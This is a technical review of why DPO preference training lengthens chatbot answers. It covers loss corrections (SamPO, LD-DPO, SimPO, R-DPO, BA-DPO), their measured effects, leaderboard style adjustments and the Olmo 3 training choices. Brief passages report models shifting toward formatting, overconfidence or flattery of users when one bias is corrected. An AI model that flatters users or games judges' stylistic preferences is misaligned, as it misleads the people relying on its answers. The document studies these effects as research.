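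Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different derivation of length bias. A long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one, because its probability is the product of more token probabilities. They show that DPO's loss is more sensitive to a change in the probability of the less probable response in a pair, and infer that training mainly raises the probability of preferred responses that are long. But the loss is more sensitive to that response only when changes are measured in raw probability. The loss is computed from log-probabilities, and it is equally sensitive to changes in the log-probability of either response. The derivation therefore doesn't establish a length bias, although the correction based on it may still work.

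Three methods change how the loss counts tokens:

- SamPO picks tokens at random from the longer response until it has as many as the shorter one contains, and adds up only those. In the example above, both answers then have an implicit reward of about 0.5, and the predicted preference for the longer one drops from 73% to 50%.
- LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies the log-probabilities of the remaining ones by a factor between 0 and 1. If the same factor of 0.5 applies to both the trained model and the reference, the 300-token answer has an implicit reward of 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the predicted preference for it is 62%. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO.
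- SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages over tokens instead of adding them up, and uses no reference policy.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, describe SimPO's loss, which depends on each response's average log-probability per token. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ as these averages for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

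where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Two answers whose tokens have the same average log-probability get the same score, however long they are.

Lu and colleagues also tried averaging DPO's log-ratios and rescaling the result by the mean length of the pair. This shortened Tulu 2's answers from 372 tokens under DPO to 283, a larger reduction than SamPO's, but won fewer comparisons. They think averaging hides useful differences between individual tokens.

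### Extrapolation to longer answers

Park and colleagues attribute the lengthening to "out-of-distribution bootstrapping", in which the implicit reward becomes biased toward length on responses outside the training distribution. They calculated implicit rewards for the recorded responses and for new answers that the trained models wrote. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward among the recorded responses, but 30% to 46% among the models' own answers.

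A simpler explanation is that a model's own tokens tend to have positive log-ratios. At each position, the average log-ratio of tokens sampled from the trained model is the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the reference policy, which is never negative. The implicit reward summed over the model's own answer will therefore tend to grow with length, whatever the model has learned about length. This doesn't apply to the recorded responses, which come from other sources, and training raises some of their log-ratios while lowering others.

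This effect can be large, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose each token's log-ratio averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the others, and answers average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 60. The variance due to length is $0.05^2 \times 60^2 = 9$, and the variance due to individual tokens is $0.3^2 \times 150 = 13.5$. Length then explains 9/22.5, or 40%, of the variance in reward, so a result like Park and colleagues' can arise without extrapolation.

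Their controls support the same conclusion. The relationship between reward and length also appeared in models they trained with a length penalty, whose answers were much closer to normal length. If unusual length caused the relationship, it should have weakened in those models. A better test would compare length with the average log-ratio per token, or score each model's answers with a separately trained DPO model.

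The word "bootstrapping" is also misleading, because DPO doesn't build one value estimate on another or score the model's own answers during training. Its implicit reward is calculated from the policy, so a high reward for long answers means only that those answers have become more probable than they were under the reference policy. This weakens Park and colleagues' argument that any exploitation must come from the implicit reward because the policy is optimal for it.

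Some extrapolation in length probably occurs, at least on TL;DR. A summary of 76 tokens, twice the average preferred length, is nearly three standard deviations above the mean, so the data contain few like it. Lengths in HH vary much more. They roughly follow an exponential distribution, with many short responses and a few very long ones. If the mean of such a distribution is 80 tokens, about 14% of responses exceed 160, so a model whose answers average 160 tokens is still mostly producing lengths that appear in the data.

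The TL;DR result also varies between experiments. Lu and colleagues trained a Pythia model of the same size, and its summaries averaged 54 tokens, about 1.4 times the length of the preferred ones. In both experiments, DPO moved toward longer summaries, which the data covers less well, whereas a pessimistic learner would give low scores to summaries longer than almost any in its data.

### Labels that favour length

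DPO can amplify small preferences, so a 5% difference in average length between preferred and rejected responses could be enough to double the length of a model's answers. As a rough model, suppose judges' rewards rise by a small amount $c$ for each extra token, and other differences in quality are unrelated to length. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, preferred responses will be longer than rejected ones by about $c\,s^2$ tokens on average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of length. In HH the difference is 3.9 tokens and $s$ is about 74, so $c$ is about 0.0007. Judges with this reward would choose a response 100 tokens longer only 52% of the time.

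DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of a response with $L$ tokens by $\exp(cL/\beta)$. If the reference lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the new average length is

$$\frac{1}{1/m - c/\beta}$$

With $m = 80$, the ideal policy's average length is about 180 tokens at β = 0.1, more than twice the original average, and 90 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05 there is no finite average, and the ideal policy would favour longer answers without limit. The lengths in TL;DR are closer to a bell curve, for which the average rises by the length difference in the data divided by β. With a difference of 2.7 tokens and β = 0.1, a typical summary would grow by 27 tokens, from 38 to 65.

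Only a small change in the model is needed to double the average length from 80 tokens to 160. Its chance of ending the answer after any given token has to fall from 1.25% to about 0.6%. The calculation assumes a very simple reward and perfect training, but it comes close to the doubling that Park and colleagues observed, and it reproduces the effect of β. Labels alone could therefore account for much of the increase, even if the loss has no defect in how it counts tokens.

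Park and colleagues' correction, R-DPO, acts on this cause. They subtract a cost of α per token from the reward in the KL-penalized objective and repeat DPO's derivation. With $u_w$ and $u_l$ again as the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ as their lengths in tokens, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta u_w - \beta u_l + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

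Suppose judges prefer a 300-token answer to a 100-token one 73% of the time. With α = 0.005, the length term is 0.005 × 200 = 1 when the longer answer wins, which by itself predicts a 73% preference. The model can then fit the labels without making the longer answer more likely. Training gives less weight to pairs won by the longer answer and more to pairs won by the shorter one.

R-DPO brought the models' average answer length close to the starting model's. At the same β, it raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers were equally long, an R-DPO model with a small β had a win rate close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR than a DPO model with β = 0.5. The R-DPO models had a higher KL divergence from the reference policy, so a model can change a great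 deal without writing longer answers.

In the two-epoch run on HH, the R-DPO model's win rate improved steadily. It finished with a higher win rate than DPO, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. It is unclear how strong the correction was in that run, because the paper gives α = 0.1 but elsewhere lists no value above 0.01 for HH. Its values for TL;DR also vary, from 0.05 in one place to 0.5 in another.

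R-DPO also exposes a weakness in the label calculation. If α is 0.01 and judges' rewards rise by only 0.0007 per token, each extra token lowers the net reward, and the ideal policy with β = 0.1 would write answers of about 10 tokens. But Park and colleagues' models wrote slightly longer answers than the starting model. Evidently, either training stops well short of the ideal solution or something besides the labels also lengthens the answers. The agreement between the calculation and the observed doubling is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

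Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model the bias in the labels directly. They assume that a judge adds a fixed bonus θ to the reward of any response with a stated feature, such as being much longer than the alternative. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta u_w - \beta u_l + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

where δ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise. R-DPO requires the developer to choose α, whereas BA-DPO estimates θ during training, either as one value for all judges or as a shared average with an adjustment for each judge. The bonus is not part of the trained model, so it doesn't affect the answers directly.

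Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels can't determine the overall level of θ. If the true reward of every long response rose by one unit and every judge's bonus for length fell by one unit, the predicted judgements would stay the same. The labels therefore can't be used to tell whether long answers are better or judges merely like them. In their experiments, BA-DPO started with θ at zero and the model at the reference policy, and training assigned most of the judges' shared preference for length to θ. Whether that is right depends on how much length the developer thinks users need.

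Preference training can also shorten a model's output when the pairs favour it. Peng and colleagues trained four reasoning models on pairs in which the preferred continuation followed one promising line of thought to a correct answer and the rejected one switched to other ideas. Average token use fell by 19% to 35%, and average accuracy rose slightly on all four models. Their loss averages over tokens, as SimPO's does, so the shortening can't come from summing over tokens. The effect depends on the pairs, unlike the survival instinct in the grid world, where pessimism favoured long episodes whatever the labels were.

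### How well the corrections work

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six models trained with UltraFeedback. A "base" model here had only basic fine-tuning before preference training, while its developers had already trained a "chat" or "instruct" model extensively. The figures are average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2, in tokens:

| Model | Start | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
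|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by 8% to 41%. SimPO and SamPO, which only change how the loss counts tokens, still left every model's answers longer than before training. SamPO removed between 9% and 59% of DPO's increase. R-DPO, which adds a term to offset a preference for length in the labels, left answers shorter than before training for five of the six models. This suggests that summing over tokens in the loss causes only part of the lengthening, although the size of R-DPO's effect depends on α, the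 weight chosen for its extra term.

DPO doesn't always make answers longer. On MT-Bench, the same Qwen2 instruct model's answers fell from 359 tokens to 321 after DPO. Lu and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter instruct version of Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, and its answers on AlpacaEval 2 stayed at about 420 tokens, which they attribute to the model's extensive earlier training. Liu and colleagues found a 21% increase with the same model, dataset and benchmark, so differences in training or sampling settings must matter.

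LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all six models, but Liu and colleagues also tuned it more. They tried factors from 0.1 to 1.0 and used the best one for each model, while they ran R-DPO and SimPO with a single setting. The best factor for the three chat and instruct models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens completely did worse, which they take as a sign that those tokens contain information people value.

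One LD-DPO ablation applied the method's factor, which reduces the influence of extra tokens, only to the preferred responses, only to the rejected ones, or to both. This shortened Llama 3's answers by 41, 42 and 85 tokens respectively. The result for rejected responses is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the token sum, under which reducing the influence of their extra tokens should weaken the push against long answers and so make the model's answers longer. Lowering the probability of a long rejected answer may therefore move some of that probability to other long answers.

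SamPO's effect varies even more across tasks. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, it shortened dialogue answers on HH from 250 tokens to 113, but lengthened TL;DR summaries from 54 tokens to 70. R-DPO barely changed the length on HH, averaging 246 tokens. The HH comparison may be unreliable, because DPO and three of its variants all averaged between 246 and 254 tokens, which could mean that many answers were cut off at a limit of about 256.

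Ferrara and colleagues tested the methods on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, three times for each method:

| Method | Tokens: 0.5B | Tokens: 8B | Accuracy gap: 0.5B | Accuracy gap: 8B |
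|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 344 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | 317 | −0.040 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 0.088 | 0.061 |

SamPO produced longer answers than DPO on the small model, by much more than the variation between runs. On the larger model, the difference was within the margin of error. BA-DPO, shown here with one bonus for all judges, removed about half of DPO's increase in length without moving further from the reference policy than DPO did. The remaining half could come from real advantages of longer answers, from the token sum, or from smaller differences in length, which BA-DPO's yes-or-no feature ignores.

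The accuracy gap is how accurately a model's implicit reward predicts new human judgements on pairs of responses with very different lengths, minus its accuracy on other pairs. Ferrara and colleagues treat a gap of zero as meaning that the length bias is gone. Because the gap was negative for R-DPO, they conclude that R-DPO reversed the bias and taught the model to prefer shorter responses.

A negative gap doesn't prove this, because the human judgements are biased too. Suppose one response is better by one unit of reward, and judges add a bonus of one unit to whichever response is longer. On pairs of similar length, they choose the better response 73% of the time. On pairs of different lengths, they choose it 88% of the time if it is longer and 50% if it is shorter, which averages 69% if the two cases are equally common. A reward that ignored length would then have a gap of −0.04, the same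 as R-DPO's. By this reasoning, R-DPO may have come close to removing the bias, and BA-DPO's gap near zero may mean that some of it remains. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length.

### Answers that end too soon

Corrections for length can also make answers too short to be useful. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on HH, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" where the preferred response was "I'll give you the links." GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so a high win rate didn't guarantee an informative answer. On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens, some of them ungrammatical, and won only 33% of comparisons.

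SimPO scores answers by their average log-probability per token, which may favor such answers. A short stock phrase can score very high because each token is easy to predict, while the specific names and facts in a longer answer are harder to predict and lower its average. DPO's log-ratios compare each token's probability with its probability under the reference policy, so a phrase gets no advantage just because it was already predictable. Lu and colleagues did not test this possible mechanism. The effect also isn't inevitable, since SimPO's answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments were longer than the starting models'.

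R-DPO can shorten answers too much when α is too large. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that α = 0.02 reduced the small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the reference policy's. With α = 0.005, its answers were slightly longer than the reference policy's. The right value depends on how strongly the labels favour length, which differs between datasets.

### Biases that move to other features

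Removing a length bias can strengthen a different one. In the same run with α = 0.02, about 70% of R-DPO's answers contained Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points, compared with 62% for DPO and 58% for the reference policy. These figures are adjusted for length. Judges in MultiPref favoured formatting about as strongly as length, so a model could still benefit from formatting after the length bias was removed. Ferrara and colleagues describe this as an example of the "reward bias substitution" that Lamparth and colleagues identified.

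In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment, described earlier, the length penalty cut average answers from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. R-DPO and SamPO may not have the same effect.

Flattery could also change with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whose behaviour other Reddit users had judged to be wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not. A correction that rewards brevity might therefore encourage flattery, although their measure of flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

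They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, including R-DPO. The published evidence doesn't rule out substitution for any of them, because no study measured how the other relevant features changed in the trained model's own answers. Ferrara and colleagues' later test of formatting is a partial exception, but it covers only one additional feature.

### DPO and online RL

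Lu and colleagues describe the dependence on token counts as a drawback unique to DPO, since a reward model in RLHF gives each response a single score. But RLHF does not necessarily produce shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can also have a strong length bias, and online RL can then find long answers that score well.

No experiment in this section compared the answer lengths of models trained with DPO and with an online method on the same preference pairs, so these experiments can't show whether DPO lengthens answers more than RLHF does. A fair comparison would use the same starting model and labels and measure length at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, because both methods can produce longer answers just by moving further from it.

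## Observations of released chatbots

DPO made the answers of Tülu 2, an open chatbot, about 40% longer. Developers of several later open models have changed their loss functions or training data to limit this effect. Long answers tend to win votes on leaderboards, but leaderboard results can't show how much of the length of a chatbot's answers comes from DPO.

### Leaderboards and answer length

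In 2024, Park and colleagues published a chart of win rate against answer length on AlpacaEval. The best open models matched strong closed ones on raw win rate but fell well behind after a correction for length. At the time, nine of the top ten models on a different leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, used DPO, so it was an obvious possible cause of the open models' longer answers.

The chart can't establish that DPO was responsible. The leading closed models were also trained with some form of RLHF, which can lengthen answers too, and their developers did not publish the details. The judge may also have exaggerated the advantage of long answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier comparisons of 13-billion-parameter models in which a model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in its answers.

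Human votes are open to the same problem. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena (now Arena), introduced "style control" for its rankings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. Arena normally fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each chatbot a single strength $s$. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two answers:

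$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The four features $z_k$ are the differences in token length and in the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly its feature sways voters. The length feature is the difference between the two lengths, divided by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Suppose two chatbots have equal strength, one writes 600 tokens and the other 300, and the length coefficient is 0.6. The longer answer then wins 55% of the time, but the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it ranks the chatbots equally.

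AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas Arena uses the same coefficients for all chatbots. Arena's method can therefore still give a chatbot a higher strength if its extra text is unusually useful.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest version of GPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had the largest effect of the four style features.

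Meta used DPO to train Llama-3.1-405B, which rose in rank after the adjustment. If DPO always produced chatbots that won votes through length, the model should have fallen instead. Its rise doesn't rule out that DPO made its answers longer, because Arena compares finished chatbots with one another, not with their earlier checkpoints.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also warn that their analysis is observational, so what looks like an effect of length may be due to useful detail. They propose randomized trials to separate the two.

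Voters may also respond to qualities that length and formatting don't capture. A chapter on style in an RLHF textbook published by Manning attributes the very high Arena scores of the Llama 3 Instruct models to their more "fun" personality. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to the number of emojis and to five levels of sentiment. Arena acknowledges that this analysis has the same limitation, since cheerful answers may also be better ones.

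System prompts make it even harder to trace the length of a chatbot's answers to its training, because a company can ask for brief or thorough answers in instructions that users never see. The AlpacaEval tests described earlier showed how much such requests can change a model's win rate.

### Checkpoints before and after DPO

Checkpoints saved before and after the DPO stage avoid most of these problems. Hu and colleagues compared such checkpoints for three sizes of Tülu 2, using AlpacaEval and their own AdapAlpaca, which chooses a baseline answer of similar length:

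| Parameters | Increase in answer length | Win-rate gain on AlpacaEval | Win-rate gain on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 39% | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 44% | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 45% | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Answers became longer at every model size, and the increase was no smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain in win rate remained when the baseline answers were of similar length, so longer answers don't explain all of it. The exact share is uncertain because AdapAlpaca changes the content of the opposing answers as well as their length. The comparison also measures the DPO stage as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the preference labels.

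The next version, Tülu 3, used a length-normalized form of DPO, which averages the log-ratio over the tokens of a response instead of adding it up. The preference pairs contained answers from a varied pool of models, judged by GPT-4o. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that ordinary DPO and SimPO were also tried, but only the length-normalized form improved on the starting checkpoint's overall benchmark score. These scores are a reason to prefer the normalized loss, but they don't show that it shortened the answers.

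Averaging has since become common in open models. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses it with β = 5, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026). *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the same loss and β for a much smaller model. Its developers chose averaging to remove the length bias of a summed reward.

Averaging stops the reward from growing with length, but training can still change the probabilities of long and short answers by different amounts. Suppose a 100-token answer and a 300-token answer both have an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token. With β = 5, both have an implicit reward of 0.05. But the shorter answer is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as under the reference policy, and the longer one is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely. If the average log-ratio were −0.01, the longer answer's probability would fall by a larger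 factor than the shorter one's.

The β of 5 is also less conservative than it looks next to the usual 0.1 for ordinary DPO, because averaging divides each response's total log-ratio by its length. It has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one.

*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes another approach, which its developers credit in part to Llama 3. They excluded the tokens that end a response from the DPO loss for both responses in a pair. Preferred and rejected responses share these tokens, so DPO would otherwise try to make them both more and less likely. They also added a supervised term, with a weight of 0.2, that raises the probability of the preferred responses. Their stated reasons were stability and performance, not length. Excluding the end tokens prevents DPO from directly teaching the model when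 to stop, but changes to shared parameters can still affect the length of its answers.

Other comparisons of checkpoints show that a stage's effect can't be reliably guessed from the finished model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many continuations OLMo 2 models treated as plausible while writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, which went through the same two stages in the same order, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

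*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked odd habits that Tülu 3 models picked up during supervised fine-tuning. DPO and the later RL stage strengthened some habits and weakened others, in no predictable pattern. Most persisted to the end of training. A stylistic quirk in a chatbot trained with DPO may therefore predate its DPO training.

### Length control in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how a developer dealt with length bias in DPO. The Allen Institute for AI released two kinds of Olmo 3 chatbot. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. The institute trained both with supervised fine-tuning, then length-normalized DPO with β = 5, and then online RL with rewards from automatic checks and a language-model judge.

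Many of the preference pairs needed no judge, because for each prompt Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. This method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that the contrast between two responses matters more than the quality of either. For the Instruct models, the developers added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. They included answers from weak models in each set of candidates and used the worst answer as the rejected one. They also added 10,000 multi-turn prompts.

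In both kinds of pairs, the preferred response tended to be longer. GPT judges tend to prefer longer responses, and large models tend to write more than small ones. In one-fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in one-fifth of the Qwen pairs it was at least 564 tokens longer.

The developers report that models often learn this bias during preference training and then write much longer answers. To reduce it in the Instruct models, they kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This substantially shortened the models' answers. Because the loss already averaged over tokens, the result is good evidence that the content of the pairs can lengthen answers even when the loss does not sum over tokens. This agrees with the earlier results for SimPO.

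*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests the labels more directly. It used GPT-4o to relabel responses originally ranked by the size of the model that wrote them. DPO on the GPT-4o labels produced answers about 200 characters longer, on average, than DPO on the model-size ranking. The responses came from the same collection, which suggests that the labels caused the difference.

Shorter answers lowered Olmo 3's scores on mathematics benchmarks, where writing out more steps helps. But in informal tests, its developers almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model, so they chose it. After online RL, it also outperformed the models that had started with longer answers. The developers suggest that a concise model could make better use of the limited response length during RL, which was 8,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. They knew what they were hoping to achieve, so their preference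 is weaker evidence than a blind study with ordinary users would be.

The published results for each stage include length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 21.8% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 42.2% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Think 7B | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Think 32B | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |

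DPO raised the win rate of every model, and online RL then lowered it for three of the four. For Instruct 32B, online RL reversed more than a third of the gain from DPO, so testing only the finished model would miss that part. The tables don't report answer lengths, so it is unclear how much of the gain still comes from longer answers despite the length correction.

Olmo 3 also provides evidence about whether DPO works by keeping a model close to its data. Further supervised training on the preferred Qwen responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 72.9. Since imitating the preferred responses was harmful, the improvement must have come from the contrast between them and the rejected ones. The developers did not try random or reversed labels, which would be the closest equivalent to the wrong-reward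 tests with robots.

Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles rose until training had used roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then levelled off or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition kept improving. The final models trained on each pair only once, so the developers treated limiting the number of pairs as a form of early stopping. The decline resembles the overoptimization in controlled experiments, but the two are hard to compare without a measurement of KL divergence.

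### Requests missing from the preference data

Preference data can't represent everything that users ask for. Olmo 3's developers list the sources of their prompts, which makes it possible to compare how the Instruct 7B model changed on tasks with and without dedicated preference pairs:

| Benchmark | Dedicated prompts in the DPO data | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 0 | 18.0 | 28.4 |
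| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 0 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 41,647 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| Programming (HumanEvalPlus) | 41,647 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27,089 | 65.1 | 79.6 |
| Safety | 26,671 | 89.5 | 89.9 |

The model improved by ten points on logic puzzles, although the developers had used their puzzle collection only for supervised fine-tuning. Its score on one programming benchmark fell slightly despite more than 40,000 programming prompts in the DPO data. In separate experiments, increasing the share of programming prompts lowered programming scores. The number of prompts in a category was therefore a poor guide to the effect of DPO, at least on these benchmarks.

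General collections such as UltraFeedback may contain some puzzles, and the mathematics pairs could have taught reasoning that transfers to them. The improvement is still hard to explain if DPO helps only on requests like those in its data. But the improvement is evidence about prompts missing from the data, whereas the coverage theorems are about missing responses to a given prompt. A model can do well on a new kind of request and still give a bad response that no comparison ruled out.

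After DPO, both Think models became slightly worse at following precise instructions, such as a required number of words. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which tests this skill, fell from 83.9 to 80.6, and the smaller model's fell from 77.9 to 75.9. The DPO data included thousands of prompts of this type, so a lack of them can't fully explain the drop. Online RL, which rewarded the models for meeting each constraint, later raised the scores to 89.0 and 88.2. The Instruct 32B model's safety score also fell after DPO, from 92.1 to 88.9, while the smaller Instruct model's hardly changed. A developer who checks only the average score could miss such losses, much like the loss of helpfulness in the earlier safety experiment.

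### Whether users want longer answers

People's choices between chatbots are the most plentiful evidence about what users want. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking based on comparisons that users make during their own conversations. After each vote, the interface suggests switching to the winning model. The ranking adjusts for answer length and Markdown, and also for loading time, because people might otherwise vote for whichever answer appears first. On September 20, 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. The need for these adjustments suggests that presentation influences people even when they have a real task. The votes also don't record whether an answer helped the user complete that task.

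*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Having evaluators rate qualities such as accuracy separately, instead of giving one overall score, made language-model judges noticeably better, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Penalizing an answer for being too short is reasonable, because such an answer can be useless, but rating it below a false answer is harder to defend.

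Such preferences can make chat evaluations misleading. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. The judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. Chat evaluations and instruction-following tests can therefore rank models differently, as happened with Olmo 3. Extending the online RL of the Think 32B model raised its score on IFBench, a second test of precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, so a developer who relied on AlpacaEval alone would have kept the earlier version, which was much worse at following instructions.

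### Reading time, cost and hidden reasoning

The extra reading time for a single answer is usually small. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, DPO added between 31 and 68 tokens to the average AlpacaEval answer. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, the extra text takes about 6 to 13 seconds to read. Someone who reads 50 answers a day would spend about 5 to 11 more minutes reading. If a provider charges by the token, the cost of the output rises in proportion to its length.

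Response length has to be calculated separately for reasoning models, because much of what they generate is not part of the answer. During online RL, Olmo 3's reasoning models produced more than 10,000 tokens per response on average. When the developers tested the finished models, they removed the reasoning before scoring the answer. For a user who sees only the answer, the hidden tokens add to the bill and the waiting time, but not to the reading time. Counting all generated tokens would make such a model look extremely verbose even if its answers were brief.

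Supervised training can also move this kind of reasoning into the visible answer. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers added long reasoning examples to the fine-tuning data of an Instruct model. Scores on science and mathematics benchmarks improved, but the model's answers began to include long reflections, internal monologues and backtracking, which the developers considered unnatural for a general chatbot. This happened before any preference training, so a rambling answer from a model trained with DPO may not be caused by DPO. Further fine-tuning can also remove the reasoning. Olmo 3's Instruct models began from a checkpoint that had learned to write long reasoning, but they wrote concise responses without it after fine-tuning on direct answers.

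Long outputs take up developers' time and compute as well. For online RL of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the Olmo 3 team used 20 machines to generate responses and only 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent three-quarters of their time waiting for new text.
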